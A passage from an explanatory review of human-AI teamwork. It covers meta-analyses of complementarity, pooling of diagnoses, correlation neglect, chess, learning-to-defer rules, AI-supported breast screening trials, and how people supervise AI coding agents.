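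| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments in 74 papers | 451 experiments in 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

On average, AI improved people's performance, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The g of −0.35 comes from 171 results in the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone. Nearly nine in ten experiments did not test the AI alone, so they could not have detected complementarity.

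These averages hide a great deal of variation, and the 2024 analysis linked much of it to who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One team of researchers had run three tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In two of them, the results were:

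| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that people usually keep their own answers, which does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI but a lot when they are less accurate. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who always kept their own answers would have scored 81 per cent on the bird task, not 90.

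A very strong AI can also make people less willing to correct it. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this effect, which they call the "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks human-AI teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

The type of task also made a difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Human-AI teams did worse than the better of their two members when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. When writing a report, the person and the AI can each do the parts they are good at, whereas in most of the decision experiments both produced a complete answer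 and the person then chose.

The 2026 analysis partly supports this explanation. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues looked at one feature at a time and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so these results need testing in new experiments. For example, researchers who divided a task between people and AI may have picked one that divides easily. The analysis also linked AI explanations to larger gains over people working alone, a link not found in 2024.

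The loss of 0.35 is fairly robust to unusual results. Without the eight experiments whose results were furthest out of line, it shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The AI agents may have missed or misread studies. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers identify the better member after seeing the results, and in a small experiment that member may have done better partly by luck.

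The main limitation is that these are averages over very different tasks, mostly in designs where the AI advises and the person decides. They are a good reason not to assume complementarity, but they don't show that it can't be achieved.

### Pooling answers instead of giving advice

In a *pooling* design, the person and the AI each give an answer without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

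A program matched different names for the same disease and then scored every diagnosis. The first on a list got one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight for the accuracy of the source, which it had learned from a separate set of cases. Here is an invented patient with chest pain, with all weights equal:

| | First choice | Second choice |
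|---|---|---|
| Physician | Inflammation around the heart | Blood clot in the lung |
| Model A | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
| Model B | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |

The blood clot gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets one, so it comes top although nobody put it first.

One physician pooled with one model did better than either alone. Even the five models together, which outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, improved when the researchers added a single physician. Combining them helped because physicians and models missed different things. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. When models were wrong, they tended to agree with each other more than with physicians, so a second model is more likely than a physician to repeat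 the first one's mistake.

The models date from about the time of GPT-4, and newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves less for a physician to add. The platform also chose cases partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. No physician used the pooled list to treat a patient. If a hospital showed the list to doctors as advice, they might ignore it.

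Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared pooling with advice. In their pooling rule, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with tasks ranging from detecting skin cancer to detecting faked videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

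The difference comes from how each design settles disagreements:

| | Advice: the same person decides | Pooling: a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong: how often the AI's answer wins | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right: how often the person's answer wins | 80% | 47% |

People who have already formed a view tend to keep it, whether or not the AI is right. The second person has no earlier answer to defend, so she sides with a correct AI twice as often. She also sides with a wrong AI more often, probably because the cases that mislead the AI also mislead many people. But the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the gain outweighed the loss.

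Applying these rates to the 250 disagreements in the first version of the loan example gives a rough estimate of the team's performance. A clerk who receives advice would adopt 51 of the software's 150 right answers and keep 80 of her own 100. The team would get 831 applications right, more than the clerk's 800 but fewer than the software's 850, which is the pattern in both meta-analyses. With a second clerk to break ties, the team would get about 854 right, slightly more than the software.

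But pooling did not always beat the AI alone in the real datasets. In one task, people telling real hotel reviews from fake ones scored 51 per cent against the AI's 87, so a second person was nearly guessing and no use as a tiebreaker. The method also needs that second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, so part of its advantage over advice comes from extra labour. The researchers simulated the tiebreaks from judgements that people had made without AI. A real tiebreaker might know that a colleague's answer differed from the software's, and might side with the colleague out of loyalty.

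### Counting the same evidence twice

Two team members can answer separately and still rely on the same evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has about a 6.5 per cent chance of having it. If both flag it after looking at different evidence, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

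This example comes from Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. If both flags instead rest on the same shadow on the same scan, the AI's flag adds nothing, and the probability is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83 per cent. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The expected squared errors are:

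- Person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (p + a)
- Person who double-counts, with AI: 1 / (p + h + a) + 2λa / (p + h + a)²

Here h is the precision of the person's evidence, a is the precision of the AI's, and p is the precision of what anyone would assume before looking at the case. Precision is one divided by the variance, so more precise evidence leaves smaller errors. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The last term is the loss from overlap, both because the AI repeats what the person knows and because she mistakenly counts it again.

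Suppose p and h are both 1, as in the charts in the paper. If the AI's precision is 3 and the overlap is a quarter, the person alone has an error of 0.5, the AI alone 0.25, and the two together 0.26. The AI has improved the person's estimate a great deal, but the bank would do slightly better without her. The best arrangement changes with the overlap and the AI's precision:

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
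|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI precision up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 80% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When a person already knows more than half of the AI's evidence, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. When the overlap is very high, the pair is never the best choice. A bank, for example, should then switch from a clerk to software as soon as the software is better than the clerk.

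Amin and colleagues conclude from this that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. A person who correctly accounted for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's would never make its estimates worse, so there would be no reason to remove her on grounds of accuracy. They recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI to predict what people miss. At the loan desk, the software could mark the reasons that come from papers the clerk has already read.

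The model's conclusion holds only if the AI reaches the precision at which automation beats the pair, which is 2.6 in the first row of the table. If the records available to the AI cannot raise its precision above 2, the pair will always be the best choice. A clerk who can telephone an employer, for example, may have evidence that the AI could not get from the bank's files even with more computing power.

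Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real workplace, so a bank can't tell which row of the table applies to it. People also make mistakes other than correlation neglect, which gives too much weight to evidence that both sides share. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, they mostly gave the AI too little weight. Either mistake can make a team perform worse than its AI alone, but the remedies differ.

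### Chess as a test

Chess has a longer record of people working with a superior machine than almost any other activity. In freestyle tournaments, players may use any computers or help they like. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers and four chess programs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a team of a grandmaster and another strong player, who also had computers. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were, a gap that would make an ordinary game hopeless. They also finished ahead of Hydra, a powerful chess machine.

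The amateurs were much weaker at chess than their programs, so they must have contributed something other than good moves, perhaps skill in comparing the programs and deciding which positions to examine further. A weaker member can therefore help a team, even though the 2024 meta-analysis found that when the AI was stronger than the human, the team usually did worse than the AI alone.

Mixed teams kept doing well after one surprising win that could have been luck. Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that a team led by a chess program's developer won the sixth event of the series, with three other mixed teams half a point behind. By then, programs on ordinary computers had beaten the best human players.

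*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the play of mixed teams and computers alone from 2005 to 2008, using a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge their moves. Mixed teams produced 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The people probably helped, but by less than the tournament results suggest.

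The best evidence on what happened next comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs freely. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents by finding strong moves that their programs had missed, including one in a 2017 game against the reigning Russian champion. He writes that programs based on neural networks have since made this very difficult, and that his best remaining hope was to build up small advantages over dozens of moves.

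He won the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of the opponents he beat had apparently entered the wrong move, and the other seems to have abandoned nearly all his games, so neither win came from outplaying an opponent. Apart from that player's games and the wrong move, the final produced one decisive result in 120 games.

This fits the part of the model in which an improving AI covers more of what the person knows. The championship shows that thousands of hours of human work, by Edwards's account, can fail to win a single game. If a company paid for that time, automation would be cheaper even if the person did not make the program play worse. The championship does not show that people made their programs play worse, because players with days to think can always play the program's move, and two near-perfect sides will usually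 draw whether or not people are involved. A direct test would match mixed teams against the same programs running alone on equal hardware.

Chess also makes it unusually hard for people to contribute, because all the relevant information is on the board and available to the program. In medicine, a patient may tell a doctor something that is not in the records. Where people gather their own evidence like this, human-AI teams should continue to outperform either member alone for longer than they did in chess, as long as the AI doesn't receive the same evidence.

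### What a measure of accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually define complementarity as a team making fewer errors than either member would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this definition omits much of what matters in a decision. A poor clerk and poor software can meet it and still make many errors together. It also ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

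At the loan desk, the team working under the two-clerk rule got about four more applications right than the software did alone. At the earlier figure of £60 a mistake, that saves £240. If reading a file costs £4, the first clerk's 1,000 files and the second clerk's 250 cost £5,000, so the bank loses money on the team even though it makes fewer mistakes than either of its members.

The measure can also hide unfairness. Suppose a team cuts total mistakes from 150 to 140, but mistakes about seasonal workers double from 15 to 30. The team has achieved complementarity overall while treating one group much worse. The bank has to count mistakes for each group separately to notice this.

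Judging by accuracy alone can also undervalue the person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare and very costly errors. Suppose two of the software's 150 mistakes are loans to fraudsters that lose £20,000 each, and the other 148 cost £60 each. The software's mistakes then cost £48,880. The clerk who receives advice makes 169 mistakes, but suppose she catches both frauds. At £60 each, her mistakes cost £10,140, and her time costs £4,000, so the less accurate arrangement saves the bank almost £35,000.

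A person may also contribute things that error counts don't measure, such as being answerable to the applicant. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore treat complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether it performs as well when the software changes. That is sensible, but the person's contribution should still be tested. A trial with 1,000 ordinary applications would contain only two of those frauds, too few to show whether the clerk catches them reliably, so the bank would have to plant more.

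## Sending each case to a person or to the machine

With both advice and approval, a person and a machine work on the same case. The bank pays for the clerk's time on every application, and in the earlier example of 1,000 applications, a clerk with advice still got fewer right than the software did alone. *Deferral* is a rule that avoids this duplication by sending each case to either a person or the machine to decide alone. The clerk is in the loop only for the applications sent to her and never sees the rest.

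### The confidence rule

The simplest rule compares the machine's confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that its own answer is right, with how often the person gets cases of that kind right. Her time costs money, so the rule subtracts a charge for it. It sends her the case if:

person's expected accuracy − cost of her time > machine's confidence

Suppose the clerk is right about 80 per cent of the time on one kind of application, and her time on each costs 0.05, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs £60, 0.05 is £3, which pays for nine minutes of her time at £20 an hour. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.80 gives 0.75, so an application goes to her if the software's confidence is 0.70 and stays with the software if it is 0.90.

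Earlier research left out the person's accuracy. In work dating back to C. K. Chow (1970), a machine could decline to answer, and each refusal carried the same fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that this is a special case of deferral, in which the person does equally well on every case. In practice, a person's accuracy varies from case to case. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. A rule that looked only at the model's confidence would pass these tumours to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the uncertain model.

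### Training a model to defer

Madras and colleagues called their alternative *learning to defer*. Developers train the model and the deferral rule together and score them on the final decisions, whoever makes them. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. With a charge for the person's time, the version in Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is:

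L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + (1(m ≠ y) + c(x)) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is the information available to the machine about the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the machine's answer and m is the person's. The rule r(x) is 0 when the machine keeps the case and 1 when it defers to the person, and c(x) is the penalty for using the person's time. 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false, and E means the average over all cases. A case that the machine keeps adds 1 to the loss if the machine is wrong. A deferred case adds c(x), plus 1 if the person is wrong. This loss is smallest under the confidence rule, with the person's accuracy estimated separately for each kind of case.

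Computers struggle to minimise this loss directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the answers that the model can give. In training, the model gets credit for the right answer, and also for "defer" whenever the person got that case right. Suppose an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and the clerk is right about 80 per cent of such applicants. The ideal model would weight "repay", "default" and "defer" in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which become 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44 when scaled to add up to one. "Defer" has the largest weight, so the clerk gets the application. (This version leaves out the cost of her time.)

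Training the two together matters most when a model can't be good at everything. Suppose 600 of the bank's 1,000 applications come from seasonal workers, whom the clerk judges well, and 400 from self-employed people, whom she judges badly. The bank can choose between two models:

| | Right on seasonal workers | Right on the self-employed | Total right, working alone | Total right, if the clerk takes the seasonal workers |
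|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 95% | 70% | 850 | – |
| General model | 80% | 80% | 800 | 890 |
| Specialised model | 60% | 92% | 728 | 938 |

A bank that compared the models without the clerk would buy the general one and end up with 48 more mistakes. The specialised model works better with the clerk because it does well on the applications the clerk handles poorly, and its failures with seasonal workers don't matter if it never decides their applications.

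Mozannar and Sontag make the same point with a model that can only separate cases by a straight line. When the model is trained alone, it fits neither of two groups well. Trained with the expert's decisions, it sacrifices accuracy on the group she handles well to fit the other. They expect specialising to help less when the model is more flexible and has plenty of data. Even then, the person may have information that the machine lacks, and the model has to learn when that information is likely to help.

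The method needs data on human decisions because m appears in the loss. For each past application, the bank needs the file, the clerk's decision and the right answer. The bank's ordinary records are a poor source because it never learns whether the applicants the clerk refused would have repaid. Once deferral begins, the clerk stops deciding the cases that the software keeps, so the bank can no longer tell whether she has become better than the software at deciding them.

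Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, arguing that people's decisions follow common patterns. But they had trouble obtaining real decisions, so they simulated the people in their experiments. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels for everyday images, but they also simulated their experts on chest X-rays. These results are good evidence that the method works when developers know how a person decides, but weaker evidence that a hospital or bank could learn how its staff decide.

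### When staff change or run short

A rule trained on one clerk's decisions fits that clerk. If she leaves and her successor knows little about seasonal work, the software will keep sending him hotel workers' cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the problem of experts who vary while the system is in use.

A bank could start with the average clerk's accuracy and update it as the new clerk's results come in. If it gives the 80 per cent average the weight of 20 past cases, and the new clerk gets 18 of his first 30 right, its estimate of his accuracy falls to 34 out of 50, or 68 per cent. With his time still costing 0.05, the software should keep any case on which its confidence is at least 0.63.

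The basic confidence rule defers cases without regard to how many the staff can review. If it sends 250 applications a day to a clerk who needs 12 minutes for each, she can read only 40 of them in eight hours. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which deals with choosing among several experts, cites a 2025 method for controlling how the work is distributed.

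The bank should rank applications by how much sending each one to the clerk would raise the chance of a right decision, then send her the top 40. This is the same as raising the charge for her time until only 40 qualify. Sending her the 40 on which the software is least confident can waste her time, because she may do little better on them. Suppose the software's confidence is 0.55 on one application and 0.70 on another, and the clerk's expected accuracy is 0.60 on the first and 0.95 on the second. Sending her the second raises the chance of a right decision by 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the first.

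### The MASAI trial

The largest completed test of a related idea with real patients is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan, although many countries are short of radiologists and the great majority of women screened do not have cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each scan.

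In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the scan unaided and then turned on marks that the software had placed on suspicious areas.

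A person still read every scan and made the decision, apart from any discussion with colleagues. The trial therefore tested how to allocate radiologists' effort, not whether screening could work without them.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
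| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The first four rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the last from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

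Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, were the trial's main outcome because they include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as the trial set out to do. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by presenting the 12 per cent reduction as established.

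Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be treated unnecessarily. The next round of screening should make the balance of benefits and harms clearer.

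Using fewer readers alone also can't explain the extra detection, since Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The scores and marks probably more than made up for the missing reader, but the trial tested the whole package and can't isolate the effect of each part.

### Scans that nobody reads

An earlier analysis of MASAI, after about 80,000 women had enrolled, recorded where the cancers were in the AI group:

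| Risk score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that rate, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading among scans scored 1 to 7, and about half an hour among scans scored 10, even with two readers. If nobody had read the low-scoring scans, screening would have missed about 2.5 per cent of the cancers it found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar estimate, based on past Norwegian scans, that using AI to select scans for radiologists could cut human reading by about 70 per cent and miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening.

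A Spanish trial came closer to true deferral. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the software classified low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers also had all 31,301 women's scans read in the standard way, so they could compare the two methods on the same women.

The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 64 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it also called back 5.5 per cent of women instead of 4.8 per cent. That is about seven more women called back for each extra cancer found, and the increase in callbacks was too large to meet the trial's standard.

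A hospital that left low-risk scans unread would also need another way to act on symptoms that women report, because a score based only on the image doesn't include them. In the MASAI analysis, about a quarter of the women called back after a score of 1 to 9 had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

A deferral rule depends on the machine's confidence, which can be badly wrong on cases unlike those it learned from. Suppose the bank starts lending to delivery riders whose pay arrives daily from several apps. The software is 0.95 confident about them but right only 60 per cent of the time. It decides all their applications itself, so the clerk never sees the ones where her judgment is most needed.

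The bank can use old applications to check that the software is right about 95 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.95. This corrects general overconfidence, but none of those applications came from delivery riders. The bank could also send the clerk a random 5 per cent of the applications that the software would otherwise handle itself. If ten riders apply each week, she will see about one a fortnight and find a mistake about every five weeks, so she may not notice a pattern for months.

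A faster safeguard is to check separately how closely each application resembles the training data and send unfamiliar ones to the clerk, however confident the software is. She might get the first 50 riders' applications, for example. The check can still miss an application that looks ordinary but isn't. MASAI had a safeguard for an easier problem. When the software failed to score a scan, which happened with 0.7 per cent of them, the scan went through standard double reading.

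### Seeing only the hard cases

Someone who receives only difficult cases may lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like and some of her skill at handling one. In the MASAI analysis, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10, compared with about one in 164 in the AI group as a whole. A radiologist who read only scans that scored 10 might come to expect cancer and call back too many women.

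Lång and colleagues tried to use this tendency by telling radiologists the score, so that the radiologists would be more willing to call women back after a high score and less willing after a low one. The rate of false alarms did not rise. This only partly answers the objection, because the radiologists also kept reading scans from the standard group. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

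The bank could copy this by mixing ordinary applications into the clerk's pile without telling her which they are. If eight of her 40 applications a day were ordinary, at £4 each, this would cost £32 a day. If the bank chose these at random, it would also learn how well she does on cases the software normally keeps, which it needs to know to update the rule.

### Unequal rates of deferral

A model trained on few applications from seasonal workers will tend to make less confident predictions about them. It might defer 40 per cent of their applications to the clerk but only 10 per cent of those from salaried staff, so seasonal workers would be four times as likely to wait days for an answer. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the clerk makes better decisions than the software. She will if she understands seasonal income, but if she is prejudiced against seasonal workers, they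 will wait longer for a worse decision.

Madras and colleagues argue that a model should defer to a person less often on cases from a group that the person treats badly. They add a penalty to the loss when the whole system, person included, makes false approvals or false refusals at different rates for different groups. In their experiments, the method made decisions fairer even when the simulated person was highly biased. But the penalty applies only to mistakes, so a bank could equalise its error rates and still make one group wait much longer for a decision. The bank has to measure waiting times separately and, if they are too unequal, hire more clerks or collect better data on the group that waits.

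MASAI can't show how such a rule affects different ethnic groups, because the researchers did not record ethnicity. England launched a larger trial on 23 November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists a cost comparison of two human readers, AI as the second reader, and AI for triage. It also lists a study of accuracy that accounts for age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. To find out whether triage itself is unequal, researchers would also need to count how often women in each group get a second reader.

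## People as supervisors of AI agents

A deferral rule assigns each case to a person or a machine before work on it starts. An *AI agent* carries out a task of many steps, using tools, with little direction between steps, so the choice between person and machine comes up again at every step. Suppose the bank's loan software reads weekly pay as monthly pay, so some applicants appear to earn less than a quarter of their real income. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the error. The agent reads the program, finds the faulty line, rewrites it, runs tests and then corrects the incomes already stored in the bank's database.

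The developer may write no code. She sets the goal and says what would count as finished. She answers the agent's questions, such as how to treat people paid every four weeks, and approves risky steps, such as changing the stored incomes. At the end she reviews the result. If she has five agents running, she also has to remember what each is doing and decide which to attend to next.

This is also supervisory control, but the agent chooses its own steps, whereas the undersea arm repeated a movement its operator had recorded. The developer therefore can't know in advance what the agent will ask her to approve.

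### Two scales for one coding task

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user.

| Role of the user | What the developer does about the weekly-pay fault | How she can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds the fault and plans the fix, while the agent suggests code on request | She controls everything |
| Collaborator | Agrees a plan with the agent, writes the new rule and leaves the tests to the agent | She can edit its work or take over any part |
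| Consultant | Tells the agent how the bank treats four-weekly pay, while the agent plans and does the work | She can pause it and ask for changes |
| Approver | Supplies a database password and confirms the change to the stored incomes | She can refuse what it submits to her |
| Observer | Reads the log while the agent fixes, tests and releases the program | She can only switch it off |

An approver is involved only in the steps that the agent submits, much like the users of the Human Tool system. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval. Horvitz's rule for when to act, ask or wait would help only if the agent could estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

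Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the user's role separately from the agent's ability, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. They are right, but the test they propose for an agent's level would measure the least human help the agent needs, which depends largely on its ability. Evaluators would run the agent alone and then add more and more help until it succeeded. The roles are still useful for deciding how strictly to control an agent, which is how *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them.

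The Human Agency Scale, from Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, starts from the task instead, and its numbers rise with the person's involvement:

- **H1:** The agent handles the task alone.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** The agent and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task.
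- **H5:** The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Rewriting the faulty line is probably H1 or H2, because tests can show whether the program converts weekly pay correctly. If the fix also requires deciding how much overtime counts as regular income, that decision is closer to H4, because it depends on the bank's lending policy. A designer can use the Human Agency Scale to determine what the task requires of the developer, and Feng's roles to check that the product lets her provide it. A developer who is only an observer can't explain the policy, so the agent has to guess. If she is the operator for an H1 task, she may spend an afternoon on something the agent could have finished in minutes.

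Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in early 2025 about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers' average desire for full automation was above 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "moderately", but only 7.1 per cent averaged 4 or more. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work.

H3 was the most common preference in 45.2 per cent of occupations. Workers rated how much collaboration a task would need, and "moderate collaboration" counted as H3. But the definition of H3 also requires that worker and agent do better together than either would alone. Nobody tested this, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams do not achieve it on average. The survey is good evidence that many workers want to stay involved, but not that their involvement would improve the work.

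### What people delegate

The most detailed figures on how people use agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The figures cover only Anthropic's users, and the company has a commercial interest in people trusting agents.

In ordinary chat, people collaborate with the AI slightly more often than they delegate a whole task to it. The Decoder reports that 52 per cent of the November 2025 conversations Anthropic (2026) studied for its January Economic Index were collaborative and 45 per cent were delegated. People delegate more to agents. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People also left more to the AI in Claude Code than in chat when both used the same model. This may be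 because the product encourages delegation or because it attracts people who already want to delegate.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. In Feng's terms, the typical user was somewhere between a collaborator and a consultant.

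The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time for experts and 4 per cent for novices. This suggests people need to know a subject well to direct an agent working on it. However, the ratings and some of the evidence of success came from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

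As people gain experience with AI agents, they move from being in the loop to being on it, approving fewer individual actions but interrupting more. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among new users to more than 40 per cent among the most experienced, and interruptions rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent proceed and interrupting when something seems unusual.

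The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification, twice as often as people interrupt it, according to ai-agent-economy in *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or the staff may have noticed fewer of them. These figures don't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

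People's accounts of how they supervise AI agents sound stricter than their practice. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, in which 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. Yet *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Both can be true, because a developer can skip the approvals and still review the finished work. The quality of their supervision then depends largely on how good that review is.

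### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025 a software company set its engineers the goal of doubling the number of code changes each of them completed, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output rose from 21.2 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Review changed as well:

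| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

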